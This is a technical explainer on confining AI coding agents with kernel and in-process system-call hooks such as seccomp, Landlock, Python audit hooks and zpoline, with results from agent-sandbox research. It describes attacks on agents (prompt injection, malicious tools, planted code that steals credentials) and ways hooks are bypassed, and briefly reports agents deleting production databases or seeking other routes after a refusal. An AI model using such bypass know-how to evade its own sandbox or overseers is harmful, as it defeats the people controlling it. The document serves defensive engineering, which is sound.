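# Runtime hooks that block AI agents' system calls: how they work, what they cost and what they miss

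## What a system call hook is and what it is meant to stop

A system call is a program's request for the operating system's kernel to do something the program cannot do itself, such as opening a file, starting another program or connecting to another machine. A hook is a point in the path of that request where added code runs and can record or refuse the request. Engineers have long used hooks to confine programs they do not trust, and they now also use them to confine AI agents, which are language models that act on a computer through tools.

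A *tool call* is an action the model requests, such as running a command or editing a file. The *agent harness* is the software that carries out these calls on the computer and returns the results to the model. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex have a shell among their tools, so they can request any command, and that command can run code that nobody has read. The code still has to go through the kernel to access a file or the network, which is the reason for putting a check there.

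### System calls and processes

The kernel controls memory, disks and network hardware directly. Everything else, from the shell to the browser, runs in *user space*, where the processor stops a program from reaching the hardware or another program's memory. The Linux man-pages' *syscalls(2)* describes the system call as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". Programmers usually make system calls through a library such as glibc, the standard C library. A library function copies the arguments into processor registers, makes the system call and turns any failure into an error number that the program can read. Linux has about 400 system calls (Kerrisk, 2023, *Using seccomp to limit the kernel attack surface*), and several of them may do nearly the same job. For example, open, openat and openat2 all open files, so a hook on only one of them doesn't stop a program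 from opening files with the other two.

A *process* is a running program with its own memory and its own ID number. Linux creates a new process with the fork call, which duplicates the calling process, according to the Linux man-pages' *fork(2)*. The new process, called the child, gets a new number and its own copies of the parent's file descriptors, which are handles to the files and connections the parent has open. The child then usually calls exec (execve in full), which replaces the program it was running with another. The process and its number stay the same, so the Linux man-pages' *execve(2)* calls the common description of this as executing a new process "highly misleading".

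A hook on the system call named fork would miss most new processes on a current Linux machine, because the fork function in glibc has for many years made a different call, clone. File descriptors stay open across exec by default, so a program can start with access to a file it could not have opened itself. A useful hook also has to cover the agent's process and all its descendants, together called its *process tree*, because a limit on the agent's own process does little good if its children escape it. Under seccomp, a Linux mechanism that filters system calls by number and by raw argument values, a child made with fork or clone inherits its parent's filters, and the filters persist through exec, according to the Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)*.

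### One tool call: "run the tests"

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug in a Python project. The agent has edited a file and is about to run the tests.

1. The model produces a tool call: the name of the shell tool and the text `pytest`. Nothing has happened on the machine yet.
2. The harness reads the text and creates a child process with clone. The child calls exec to become a shell, with `pytest` as its instruction.
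3. The shell finds a file called pytest and passes it to exec, in a further child if the shell has more commands to run afterwards. The file is a text script whose first line names the Python interpreter, so the kernel starts Python and gives it the script's path.
4. Python calls openat again and again, for shared libraries, its own modules, the project's settings and the test files.
5. The tests run. They may write temporary files, start a database or launch git, each with its own system calls and perhaps its own children.
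6. One of the files Python has loaded is not a test. An attacker put it in the repository. It opens the user's cloud credentials with openat, calls connect to reach a remote server, and sends the contents.

A check on the tool call runs between the first step and the second, when it can inspect only the word `pytest`, which would be the same if the repository were clean. Even a hook on exec would add little, because the theft doesn't start a new program. Python is already running and moves on to the next file. The first system calls that distinguish the attack from a normal test run are the openat on the credentials file and the connect that follows it.

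An agent's tool calls produce many system calls. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a system that intercepts an agent's calls for files, programs, processes and network connections and decides whether to allow each one. On ordinary bug-fixing tasks, it made an average of 28,167 decisions per task. The agent had at most 40 rounds of reasoning and tool use per task, so the system averaged at least 700 decisions per round.

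Vendors of tool-call checks acknowledge this gap. Prempti, an experimental tool from the Falco security project, intercepts a coding agent's tool calls and can allow them, deny them or ask the user. One of its sample rules denies shell commands that contain text such as `| bash`, which is commonly used to run a script directly from the internet. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, presents the tool with the example of an agent that writes, compiles and runs a malicious program. Prempti records the compile command and `./main`, but not what the program does when it runs.

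Joos and Pradel measured the consequence with 85 attacks of the kind in step 6, where running the tests or importing the project triggers the harmful code. Drift, a defence that compares each tool call with a plan drawn up from the user's task, stopped none of them. A version of the Llama Guard 4 classifier that judged each tool call cut the attacks' success rate to 17.65%, but it also refused 70.57% of the harmless calls, and the agent finished under 5% of its tasks. With AgentBouncer, 7.06% of the attacks succeeded and the agent finished 74.12% of its tasks. AgentBouncer's own developers ran the comparison, and they had to adapt Drift to a free-form shell. Even so, the set-up almost guaranteed Drift's result, because the tool calls in the attacks looked the same as those in honest work.

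*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern for violations of a project's rules. The system it describes enforces instructions such as "run tests before committing" from inside the kernel. In its benchmark, some violations happened in plain sight, some inside a script the agent had written earlier, and some behind a harmless-looking entry point. Checks at the tool-call level did about as well as ActPlane on the first group but scored nearly zero on the last.

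Checking actions at the kernel also has a drawback. A connect call contains an address and a port, so fetching a package and uploading a stolen key can look identical at that level. The tool call made the command's purpose clear, but a kernel hook has to get that information from somewhere else.

### The reference monitor

Security engineers judge such a check by a standard that dates from 1972. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would write and run their own programs on it. Controlling who could log in would not stop a malicious user who was authorised to use the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended building on a *reference monitor*, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The list can be a matrix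 with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and the permitted operations in the cells.

Anderson attached three requirements to whatever hardware and software did the checking:

- It must be tamper proof.
- It must always be invoked.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests that are demonstrably complete.

GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, met none of these requirements. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own region of memory, but the supervisor that handled the program's input and output ran without that restriction, so the check was not always invoked. The supervisor itself could not serve as the monitor because, with its supporting software, it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely. Nor was the system safe from tampering, since several teams had already broken in.

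Joos and Pradel cite the reference monitor as the idea behind AgentBouncer, and hooks on system calls meet some of Anderson's demands. Code in the kernel, or in a separate process outside the agent's control, is hard for the agent to tamper with. To know whether the check is always invoked, researchers have to measure a hook's *coverage*, the share of the agent's possible routes of action that pass through it. Hooks are weakest on size. ActPlane's enforcement engine has only about 1,800 lines of code, but it relies on the whole Linux kernel it runs in, which is far bigger than GCOS III. AgentBouncer is further from the ideal because it sends unsettled cases to a language model, which nobody can test completely.

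### Four responses

A hook can respond to an operation in one of four ways. Seccomp has a version of each, named in the last column.

| Response | What happens to the operation | In seccomp |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The kernel performs it. | SECCOMP_RET_ALLOW |
| Deny | The kernel skips it and the program receives an error. | SECCOMP_RET_ERRNO |
| Pause | The kernel holds it while another process decides. | SECCOMP_RET_USER_NOTIF |
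| Record and react | The kernel performs it and keeps a record; any reaction comes later. | SECCOMP_RET_LOG |

Denying a system call often doesn't stop the program, because many programs have a fallback for when they lack permission. For example, the command `ls` opens the system's password file to turn user numbers into names. When AgentBouncer refused that request, `ls` printed the numbers and carried on. The process that decides on a paused call is the *supervisor*. If no supervisor is attached, seccomp makes the call fail rather than letting it through.

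Systems use the word "kill" for two different things. Seccomp's kill actions end the thread or the whole process before the kernel executes the call, so they are a severe form of denial. ActPlane has a "block" response that refuses an operation beforehand and a "kill" response that ends the process after the operation. *Blocking* properly means refusing an operation before the kernel performs it. Killing the process afterwards is a *post-event reaction*, which can come too late to prevent a file from being deleted.

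### What the hook is up against

Most of the threats come from outside attackers. An attacker can put instructions into text the model will read, either in the task description or in a tool's output, which is called *prompt injection*. An attacker can also supply a malicious tool. In one of Joos and Pradel's tests, the agent had a tool called validate_patch, which checked a patch as advertised but also deleted /etc/gshadow, a system file holding group passwords. Finally, an attacker can plant code in the repository, in a package the project depends on, or in a script already on the machine. The attacker may aim to damage the machine, steal data, take remote control, or use the machine to attack someone else.

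The remaining threat is a model that misbehaves without an attacker, through a planning error, a false belief about the system or aims that differ from the user's. Joos and Pradel cite reports of agents that deleted production databases or tried to wipe a user's whole system. Their threat model allows for this, but all 340 attacks in their evaluation use payloads prepared by an outsider, so the results are weaker evidence about a model that misbehaves on its own. The difference could matter because a prepared script may fail when it meets an error, whereas a model can read the error and look for another way to reach the same goal. Zheng and colleagues give this as a reason to kill a compromised agent's process, because the agent then cannot try other channels.

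A hook treats a request to delete /etc/gshadow the same way whether it comes from a malicious tool, an injected instruction or a confused model, because the system call is the same. Some bad behaviour involves no forbidden operation. For example, an agent that writes a poor patch uses only the file access it needs. Joos and Pradel leave such cases out of scope.

### Policy escape and kernel escape

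People use "escape" for two events that call for different defences. A *policy escape* is an effect that the agent had no permission to cause, produced without compromising the kernel. The theft in step 6 is an example. The kernel worked correctly, since the user's account was allowed to open the credentials file and make the connection. A hook can prevent a policy escape if the operation passes through the hook and the hook's rule is correct.

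A *kernel escape* is a compromise of the kernel, or of the virtual machine, that enforces the limits. Code in user space makes a system call that triggers a bug and gains the kernel's powers, including the ability to turn off the hooks. Hooks can help only before that happens, by blocking calls that would reach the buggy code. Kerrisk treats each system call as a possible way to attack the kernel and observes that most programs need only a small subset, so a filter that refuses the rest leaves an attacker fewer bugs to try. The kernel documentation, *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, recommends filtering for this purpose but warns that it "isn't a sandbox". An agent that runs tests needs openat, clone, execve and connect, so bugs in those calls remain reachable.

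Joos and Pradel assume the kernel is trustworthy, and Zheng and colleagues rule kernel compromise out of scope. Their success rates therefore cover only escapes from the policy, so a low rate isn't evidence that an agent with a working kernel exploit would be contained.

Any single barrier has limits, so the usual approach is *defence in depth*. Fraunhofer's *Defence in Depth* lists an official definition of the term: using several layers of security to guard against the failure of a single component. For an agent, the layers might be a check on tool calls, hooks on system calls and a virtual machine around the kernel. They add most protection when no single flaw can defeat them all.

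## Hooks inside the process being watched

The hooks closest to an agent's code run in the same process as that code. They need no change to the kernel, and they can read the program's own data, including the full text of a path or URL. But they also share the program's memory, so the code they monitor can often alter or bypass them. Engineers built most of these hooks for logging, debugging or compatibility, and the documentation for several of them warns against using them for security.

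### Python audit hooks

Since version 3.8, Python has called *audit hooks* just before certain operations. Dower (2018) proposed them in *PEP 578*, writing that monitoring tools outside Python lack context. A network monitor might report that something began listening on port 5678, but it would lack the interpreter's information about the program state that led to it.

Each kind of operation has a named event with a fixed set of arguments, and the interpreter passes the event's name and arguments to each hook in turn. If the hooks return normally, the operation goes ahead. A hook can abort the operation by raising an exception, or it can end the process. A program adds a hook by calling `sys.addaudithook`, and Python has no function for removing one.

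Python's *Audit events table* lists well over a hundred events. These are the ones that matter most for an agent's code:

| What the Python code does | Event | What the hook receives |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a file | `open` | path, mode, flags |
| Starts a program through the subprocess module | `subprocess.Popen` | program, arguments, working directory, environment |
| Runs a shell command | `os.system` | text of the command |
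| Replaces itself with another program | `os.exec` | path, arguments, environment |
| Duplicates itself | `os.fork` | nothing |
| Connects to another machine | `socket.connect` | socket, address |
| Requests a URL | `urllib.Request` | URL, data, headers, method |

A rule about starting programs has to cover several events, because Python has several functions that start programs. In the test run from the previous section, if the planted file used Python's ordinary functions to read the credentials file, it would trigger an `open` event that includes the credentials file's path. If it then sent the contents with urllib, the hook would receive the URL and the data, so it could distinguish an upload from a download, which a kernel hook on `connect` can't do.

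Only the interpreter and its standard library raise these events. A compiled extension module can open a file through the C library without triggering the hook. If Python starts git, the hook receives the command line but no events for what git does afterwards, because exec replaces the memory that contained the hook.

Even inside Python, an event exists only where a developer has added one. The internal function that starts programs for the subprocess module had no event of its own until version 3.14. *Add missing audit hooks*, a proposed change to Python's code, lists more gaps in readline and in ctypes, which lets Python code call C functions directly. Victor Stinner, a core developer, argued on Python's bug tracker in 2021 that the events amount to a deny list, and that any forgotten event gives an attacker an opening.

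Dower said that the proposal "is not sandboxing". All past attempts to sandbox the standard Python interpreter had failed, because a sandbox has to remove features that Python itself needs. For example, an attacker can use the function that compiles text into runnable code, but Python needs it to import modules. Dower accepted that a hook can safely prevent an operation and so provide "some level of sandboxing", but he thought detection mattered more, since early blocking tends to push an intruder towards methods that are harder to detect. That argument suits a company watching its servers for intruders, but is less convincing when an agent is about to delete a database.

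Python's *Clarify in docs that sys.addaudithook is not for sandboxes* (2022) later added a blunter warning to the official documentation that malicious code "can trivially disable or bypass" hooks added with that function. According to the rest of the warning, quoted in the Python forum thread *Built-in security subsystem*, anyone who needs a hook for security should at least add it from C before the interpreter starts, and remove or closely monitor modules such as ctypes that can modify arbitrary memory. That is hard to do when an agent installs whatever packages a project requires.

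### Replacing library functions with LD_PRELOAD

When most Linux programs start, the dynamic linker loads the shared C library and connects their calls to it. If the environment variable LD_PRELOAD names another library, the linker loads that one first, and any `open` function in it replaces the C library's `open`. The replacement can read the path, return an error, or pass the call to the original. This works for Python, git and any other program that uses the shared C library, so it covers more of an agent's process tree than an audit hook does.

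The hook runs only when the program calls a library function, though, and a system call can happen without one. *zpoline* (Yasukata, Tazaki and colleagues, 2023) points out that glibc often makes system calls from internal functions that the linker can't redirect, so a program can open a file through glibc without reaching the replacement. A program with its own built-in copy of the C library doesn't use the dynamic linker. *Making 'syscall' a Privilege not a Right* (Yang, Kaoudis and colleagues, 2024) gives Go as an example of a language whose programs make system calls without the C library.

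LD_PRELOAD also affects child processes that run a new program, according to Arch Linux's copy of the linker's manual, so the hook can carry over from an agent's shell to pytest and then to git. But a parent process sets each child's environment. If a test runner starts its children with a clean environment, they run without the hook, even if nobody meant to disable it.

Wine, which runs Windows programs on Linux, ran into the same limit with its replacements for Windows library functions. Krisman Bertazi (2020), in *Kernel prctl feature for syscall interception and emulation*, reported that modern Windows games were making system calls directly, so Wine could not emulate them. He proposed a kernel feature to catch those calls.

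### Syscall User Dispatch

The feature, *Syscall User Dispatch*, has been in Linux since version 5.11. In its usual form it works like this:

1. A thread turns it on and gives the kernel a range of addresses and the location of a single byte, the *selector*.
2. When the thread makes a system call, the kernel checks where in memory the instruction is. If it lies inside the range, the kernel performs the call as normal.
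3. If it lies outside, the kernel reads the selector. The value "allow" lets the call through.
4. If the value is "block", the kernel skips the call and sends the thread a signal, SIGSYS. A handler in the same process then decides what to do.

The handler can read the call's number and arguments and any memory they point to. The kernel intercepts the call, so the handler runs whether the call came from the C library or from code the program generated at runtime. A few calls, such as reading the clock, can still bypass the handler because programs can handle them in user space through shared kernel-provided code called the vDSO.

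The Linux kernel document *Syscall User Dispatch* says that any fork or exec switches the feature off. An agent's shell does both for almost every command, so something would have to turn the feature on again in each new process. The document also says the feature "should not be seen as a security mechanism", because a malicious program can change the selector or make its calls from the exempt range. The document recommends seccomp for sandboxing.

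### Rewriting system call instructions

Sending a signal for every call is slow, so other systems rewrite the program's instructions to jump directly to the hook. On x86-64 processors, which most servers use, the instruction that makes a system call is two bytes long. A jump to a hook at an arbitrary address needs at least five bytes, so it would overwrite the code that follows.

zpoline, a system by Yasukata and colleagues, replaces the two-byte system call instruction with another two-byte instruction, which calls the address in a register named rax. A program puts the system call's number in rax before making the call, so the processor jumps to an address between 0 and the highest call number, which was 448 in Linux 5.15. zpoline fills those addresses with instructions that do nothing and puts a jump to the hook after them, so every call reaches the hook. The hook receives the same registers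 that the kernel would have received, and it can also read the program's memory.

zpoline rewrites system call instructions in memory before the program's main function starts, so it misses any in code that the program loads or generates later. Python loads compiled extension modules when a program imports them, so ordinary test runs would include such code, although most of these modules make their system calls through the C library, which zpoline has already rewritten.

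In *System Call Interposition Without Compromise*, Jacobs, Gülmez and colleagues addressed the gap with a system called lazypoline. It uses Syscall User Dispatch to catch the first call from each instruction, then rewrites that instruction as zpoline does, so that later calls skip the signal. They tested it with a C program that a compiler translated and ran on the spot. Lazypoline caught a system call in the newly compiled code, but zpoline missed it because the instruction hadn't existed when zpoline scanned the program.

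Rewriting can also break a program that does nothing wrong. Programs rely on system calls to leave most of the processor's registers unchanged, but earlier hooks did not always restore the large ones used for vector arithmetic. Jacobs and colleagues found that all ten common utilities they checked on one Linux distribution depended on those registers at least once. Lazypoline restores them by default.

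*Clair Obscur* (Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues, 2025) found that neither system reliably catches every system call and that both can corrupt a program's code or data. The paper's system, K23, adds an offline phase and uses Linux's debugging interface to fix these faults, but it relies on another mechanism to protect the hook's memory. The zpoline method also doesn't work on Arm processors, where instructions must start at aligned addresses. *ASC-Hook* (2024) describes a rewriting method for Arm.

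### The shared memory

An in-process hook lacks the protection of a separate process. The program may be able to overwrite the hook's rules and switches in memory, and the hook needs its own working system call instruction, which the program could also execute. Python code has no direct access to raw memory by default, but ctypes and compiled extensions provide it.

These hooks therefore fail Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper proof. Audit hooks and LD_PRELOAD also fail the requirement that it always be invoked, since native code or a direct system call can bypass the function they wrap. Jacobs and colleagues offer no guarantee against an attacker who targets lazypoline, and Yasukata and colleagues write that zpoline "does not offer security enhancement". *SysComb* (Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues, 2026) reviews all of these methods except audit hooks and puts its own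 filter in the kernel.

### How nexpoline protects the hook

Yang and colleagues tried to secure the hook while keeping it in the process. Their system, nexpoline, divides the process into a trusted part containing the hook and an untrusted part containing the application. Only the trusted part may make system calls.

The division relies on *memory protection keys*, a processor feature that labels each page of memory with one of 16 keys. A register called PKRU specifies which keys the running thread may read or write. A program can change PKRU with a single instruction, WRPKRU, without involving the kernel, so switching between the two parts is fast. A system call then goes through these steps:

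1. The application's call goes to nexpoline's entry code, because nexpoline has modified the C library.
2. The entry code uses WRPKRU to unlock the trusted memory, then checks that PKRU contains the expected value. If it doesn't, the process ends.
3. The entry code switches to a protected stack and sets the Syscall User Dispatch selector to "allow".
4. The hook applies its policy, which can depend on a file path or anything else in memory, and makes the call if the policy permits it.
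5. The entry code sets the selector back to "block", locks the trusted memory and returns to the application.

If the application makes a system call directly, the kernel reads the selector, which is set to "block", and intercepts the call. The application can read the selector but can't change it, because the selector is in protected memory.

A second version of nexpoline uses seccomp instead of Syscall User Dispatch. The seccomp filter accepts system calls only from one region of memory, which the application can't read. For each call, nexpoline places a system call instruction at a random address in that region and removes it afterwards. The rest of the region contains instructions that raise an alarm, so a wrong guess exposes the attacker. The address has to be random because all the threads share one filter, so any thread could use an instruction at a fixed address while it was in place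 for another thread.

Nexpoline must instead keep application code from executing WRPKRU, which could unlock the trusted memory. It scans the code for that instruction and for one other that can change PKRU. Both are longer than the two-byte system call instruction, so they appear by accident less often and are easier to exclude. Some system calls could also bypass the protection, because they change memory permissions or access memory on a program's behalf. Nexpoline restricts or bans those, and it handles signals itself so that an interruption can't leave the application running with trusted access.

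Yang and colleagues defend this design by going through known attacks on memory protection keys and giving a countermeasure for each, but they assume the hook has no bugs. Their application tests used a web server and a database, which are long-running programs, whereas an agent's shell starts a stream of short commands. Nexpoline allows exec only if the new program also loads the hook, so an agent's whole toolchain would have to be compatible with it. Nexpoline can intercept the call that sets up io_uring, a Linux interface for queuing work to the kernel, but not the individual operations sent through that interface.

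In *Secpoline*, Sturm, Schelfhout and colleagues show that a hook loaded as a shared library has another weakness, because it still shares the dynamic linker's records with the application, which can alter them to change how the hook behaves. Their system loads the hook and the application as separate programs within one process, each with its own linker and libraries, and isolates the hook with memory protection keys. They ran a version of the Falco intrusion detection engine this way, so a protected hook can now contain a large existing program. They too assume that the hook's code has no exploitable bugs.

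### What these hooks are good for

The shared memory matters much less when nobody is attacking, because an ordinary mistake doesn't tamper with the hook. Suppose an agent writes a clean-up script that computes the wrong directory and passes it to Python's `shutil.rmtree`, which deletes a whole folder. An audit hook receives the path before the deletion starts and can raise an exception that gives the file and line that made the request, and perhaps the folder the script may delete. A refusal from the kernel would normally reach the script as "Permission denied". The more detailed message gives the model a better chance of fixing the script instead of looking for another way to delete the folder.

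The same hook would have stopped the credential theft in the test run if the attacker had used ordinary Python functions and hadn't expected a hook. A better-prepared attacker could avoid it, so a rule that has to hold against hostile code must be enforced from outside the process.

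## Filters fixed before the code starts: seccomp and Landlock

Seccomp and Landlock let an ordinary Linux process give up access before it runs untrusted code. Seccomp limits which system calls the process can make, and Landlock limits which files, ports and other processes it can reach. The kernel enforces both, so the code can't disable them by overwriting its own memory, as it often could with in-process hooks. But someone has to choose the rules before the code starts.

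### How a seccomp filter works

In its strict mode, seccomp leaves a thread with only four system calls: read, write, exit and one for returning from a signal handler. That is enough for a program that only does arithmetic, but not for an agent's shell. In filter mode, the process gives the kernel a small program to run at every system call. According to the Linux man-pages, this program receives a read-only record containing:

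- the number of the system call
- the processor architecture the call was made for
- the address of the instruction that made the call
- up to six arguments, as raw 64-bit values

The filter then returns an action. The man-pages include an example that refuses one chosen call. With execve as the choice on an x86-64 machine, it works like this:

1. The filter loads the architecture and kills the process if it isn't x86-64. Number 59 means execve on x86-64 but a different call elsewhere.
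2. It loads the call number. If the number belongs to x32, a second numbering scheme that the same processors accept, it kills the process.
3. If the number is 59, the kernel skips the call and returns an error that the user chose in advance.
4. The kernel performs any other call as normal.

The example program installs this filter on itself and then tries to run the command `whoami`. The attempt fails with "Cannot assign requested address", the error the user picked.

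Besides allowing, denying, pausing and recording, a filter can have the kernel skip the call and send the thread a signal, or pass the call to an attached debugger. When a process has several filters, the kernel runs all of them on every call and takes the most severe result, in this order: kill the process, kill the thread, send a signal, return an error, pass the call to a supervisor, pass it to a debugger, log, allow. Adding a filter can therefore only tighten the limits, so code inside the sandbox can't use a new filter to restore a call that the harness's filter refuses.

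Since children inherit filters and exec preserves them, one filter on the agent's shell covers everything the shell starts. Before installing a filter, an unprivileged process must set the no_new_privs flag, which prevents programs such as sudo from gaining extra privileges when the process runs them. Without this rule, an attacker could install a filter that makes the setuid call report success without doing anything. A privileged program run under that filter would then keep privileges it had tried to drop.

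### Why a filter can forbid exec but not one program

The first argument of execve is the memory address of the program's path. The filter receives the address but can't read the path stored there, so running `/usr/bin/git` and running a downloaded virus both look like call 59 (execve) with some address. Canella, Werner and colleagues (2020) point out in *Automating Seccomp Filter Generation for Linux Applications* that this limit prevents a *check-to-use race*, in which another thread changes the path after the filter checks it and before the kernel uses it.

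The same limit applies to the path in openat and the destination in connect. Filters can, however, check arguments that are plain numbers. The first argument of socket, the call that creates a network connection's endpoint, is 1 for local Unix sockets and 2 for IPv4. A filter can therefore block all internet sockets, but not connections to one particular host. Filters also store nothing between calls, so they can't enforce a rule such as "no network access after reading a credentials file".

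Banning exec is seldom practical for an agent, because a test run starts other programs all the time. The ban could also stop the agent's shell from starting, as it did with `whoami`, since a harness would normally install the filter in a child process just before that process calls exec to become the shell. The ban suits a program that installs its own filter after starting and never needs to run another program.

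### Allow-lists and deny-lists

A deny-list blocks the calls it names and permits the rest, while an allow-list permits only the calls it names. The man-pages strongly recommend allow-lists, partly because the kernel keeps gaining system calls. When Linux added openat2, a deny-list that covered only open and openat would have let it through, while an allow-list would have blocked it until someone added it to the list.

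Attackers can also get past a deny-list by writing a forbidden value in a different way. The kernel uses only the lower 32 bits of socket's first argument, but the filter receives all 64. If a rule refuses IPv4 sockets by comparing the full value with 2, an attacker can set one of the upper bits so that the value no longer equals 2, and the kernel will still create an IPv4 socket. A rule that permits only the value 1 would refuse the altered call.

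Allow-lists can break legitimate programs. For example, glibc's `open` function switched from the `open` system call to `openat` in version 2.26, so a library update could break a program whose list allowed `open` but not `openat`.

### Landlock

Landlock can make the distinction between files that seccomp can't. The kernel consults it after looking up the file, so the decision depends on the file itself and not on the text of a path. It has been available since Linux 5.13 and doesn't need administrator rights. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, sets out the steps:

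1. The process creates a *ruleset* and lists the kinds of action it wants to restrict, such as reading files or connecting over TCP. Landlock will deny these actions unless a rule allows them, and with one exception it leaves unlisted actions alone.
2. The process adds rules. A file rule allows certain actions on a directory and everything beneath it, and a network rule allows certain actions on a port.
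3. The process sets no_new_privs.
4. It calls landlock_restrict_self. From then on, the rules apply to the calling thread and all its future children, and none of them can remove the rules.

A process can restrict itself again later. Each new ruleset becomes a *layer*, and a thread can have up to 16 layers. Every layer must allow an action on a file, and a layer allows it if at least one of its rules for the file or a directory above it does. Suppose a harness allows reading in `/usr` and the project, and a test runner then adds a layer that allows reading in `/usr` and `/tmp`. The tests can read only `/usr`.

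A Landlock layer allows access if any one of its rules matches, so it can't block part of a directory that it has allowed. A rule that allows reading the whole home directory also allows reading the cloud credentials stored there. A safe policy has to list the particular directories the code needs.

Landlock could restrict only files at first, and later versions added the rest:

| Version | What a ruleset can control |
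|---|---|
| 1 | Reading, writing, running, creating and deleting files |
| 2 | Moving or linking files between directories, which version 1 always refused |
| 3 | Cutting files short |
| 4 | TCP ports |
| 5 | Device-specific commands |
| 6 | Signals, and abstract Unix sockets (local channels that have a name but no file) |
| 9 | Unix sockets that have a file path |
| 10 | UDP ports |
| 12 | Administrative privileges and namespaces |

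Landlock versions 7, 8 and 11 changed logging and set-up. Many machines lack the newest controls, since the documentation for Linux 7.2, which Salaün dated June 2026, stops at version 10. Salaün recommends that programs check which Landlock version the kernel supports and drop any restriction it doesn't support. The program then works everywhere, but the same policy can be much weaker on an older machine. By contrast, the agent sandbox in *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), which combines Landlock and seccomp with a supervisor, won't run without Landlock version 6, which arrived in Linux 6.12.

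Even version 12 of Landlock can't restrict chmod, which changes a file's permissions, or stat, which reports its size and dates. Confined code that can't open a private key could still make the key readable by other users of the machine. Landlock's network rules specify a port but not a host. Files that the process opened before restricting itself stay open, so a harness should close any sensitive files before it starts a command.

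### A policy for "run the tests"

In the earlier example, an agent ran `pytest` and a planted file tried to steal the user's cloud credentials. Suppose the project is in `/home/ana/project` and the credentials are in `/home/ana/.aws/credentials`. A harness could apply this policy to the shell before starting it:

| Mechanism | Rule |
|---|---|
| Landlock | Read and run files in `/usr`; read files in `/etc` |
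| Landlock | Read, write, create, delete and run files in the project |
| Landlock | Read, write, create and delete files in a new temporary directory |
| Landlock | Send no signals, and connect to no Unix sockets, outside the test run |
| seccomp | Allow a list of calls that the shell, Python and git need, including execve and openat |
| seccomp | Allow socket only when its first argument is 1 (Unix sockets) |
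| seccomp | Return an error for everything else, including the call that sets up io_uring |

A working version would need a few more entries, such as the device file `/dev/null`. Three calls from the test run would go as follows:

1. **The shell calls execve on `/usr/bin/pytest`.** The number is on the seccomp list, so the filter lets it through. The kernel finds the file, and the Landlock rule for `/usr` allows running it.
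2. **The planted code calls openat on the credentials file.** Seccomp lets this through too, because openat is on the list and the path is only an address to the filter. Landlock then finds no rule on the file, on `.aws` or on any directory above them. The code receives "Permission denied". A symbolic link inside the project wouldn't help, because the kernel follows the link before Landlock checks the file.
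3. **The planted code calls socket to create an IPv4 socket.** The first argument is 2, so seccomp returns an error and the code has nothing to connect with.

If the tests need a database on port 5432, the harness could allow internet sockets and use Landlock to limit TCP connections to that port. But the attacker's server could also listen on port 5432.

The policy also lets the planted code change the project. The code could write a script into `.git/hooks`, a folder of scripts that git runs automatically, and that script could then run outside the sandbox when the user runs git there. Landlock can't protect that folder while one of its rules makes the whole project writable.

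Removing the execute permission from the project would stop the shell from starting a compiled program there, but Python could still run a script because it only needs to read the file.

### Generating a filter automatically

The hardest line of the policy to write is the list of system calls. Canella and colleagues built a tool called Chestnut to derive such lists, mostly by *static analysis*, which examines a program without running it:

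1. Chestnut finds every instruction in the program and its libraries that makes a system call.
2. It works out the call number for each one. When it has only the compiled program, it works backwards from the instruction to find the value in the relevant register.
3. It traces which functions can call which others. Without this step the list would be useless, because the standard C library contains code for almost every system call.
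4. It collects the calls that the program can reach and installs a filter that allows only those. The filter takes effect just before the program's main code begins, so it can ban exec without preventing the program from starting.

Static analysis tends to allow too much, because it includes code the program may never run. Chestnut therefore has an optional second stage of *dynamic analysis*, which runs the program, records its calls and adjusts the list. Dynamic analysis misses any call the program didn't make during the recording, so it can allow too little.

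Across 18 widely used applications, the version of Chestnut that works from source code blocked an average of 302 system calls, or 86.5%, and the version for compiled programs blocked 82.5%. The source-code version blocked exec in 50% of the applications, and the compiled-program version blocked it in 77.7%. By the researchers' count, the filters also prevented exploitation of more than 62% of 175 kernel vulnerabilities that attackers reach through system calls. An Nginx web server ran under a Chestnut filter for six months without crashing.

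These results are less encouraging for agents than for web servers. Chestnut is designed for a program that is benign but has bugs, and that needs the same system calls from day to day. An agent's shell may start almost anything, including programs the agent has just written. Analysing the Python interpreter shows what Python can do, but not what a particular script should do. Rossi and colleagues describe Confine, a container tool that records which programs run and then analyses each of them. But a single filter for the whole container has to allow every call that any of those programs needs, and a filter for an agent's process tree would have the same problem. SysXCHG can switch to a different filter at each exec, which would suit a shell, but it needs a modified kernel.

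### SysComb: changing the filter between phases

Programs often need their most powerful calls only while starting up. Nginx, for example, calls listen once to begin accepting connections and doesn't need it again while serving pages, but a fixed filter has to allow it throughout. SysComb, developed by Rossi and colleagues, changes the filter as the program moves between phases.

The developer marks the functions where new phases begin. SysComb attaches eBPF programs to those functions from inside the kernel, so neither the application nor the kernel needs changes. During a recording run, SysComb records which calls each thread makes in each phase and which phases follow which. It later enforces this record by checking each call against the list for the thread's current phase before the kernel performs the call.

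Developers can choose between two kinds of list. The "seccomp-like" option adds every call needed in a later phase to all the phases before it, so a program can only lose calls as it runs. The "least-privilege" option is stricter and gives each phase only the calls it needs, but a program can then gain calls by moving to another phase. To prevent hijacked code from exploiting this, SysComb rejects any change of phase that didn't occur in the recording.

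Rossi and colleagues tested SysComb on nine servers and databases, dividing each program's run into four phases. While the programs served requests, the seccomp-like lists allowed 20.77% fewer system calls than a single filter for the whole run, and the least-privilege lists allowed 22.05% fewer. For 17 of 45 kernel vulnerabilities, the phase-specific filter protected more of the nine programs than the single filter did.

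The lists came from the programs' own test suites, which had an average coverage of 79.3%. The researchers reran the same suites to check that the filters didn't break anything, so they couldn't detect a blocked call that a program needs only in untested situations.

SysComb is hard to apply to agents. It needs administrator rights to load its eBPF programs. It also attaches to functions in compiled programs, so a developer would have to know the Python interpreter's internals to mark phases in a Python script.

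For an agent, though, the phases are often separate commands, so a harness can give each its own fixed filter, allowing network access for `npm install` but not for the test command. If the agent puts both in one command line, a single filter has to permit everything that either command needs. Wang and Zheng use a similar example to argue that some decisions have to wait until the code is running.

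### The sandboxes built into Claude Code and Codex

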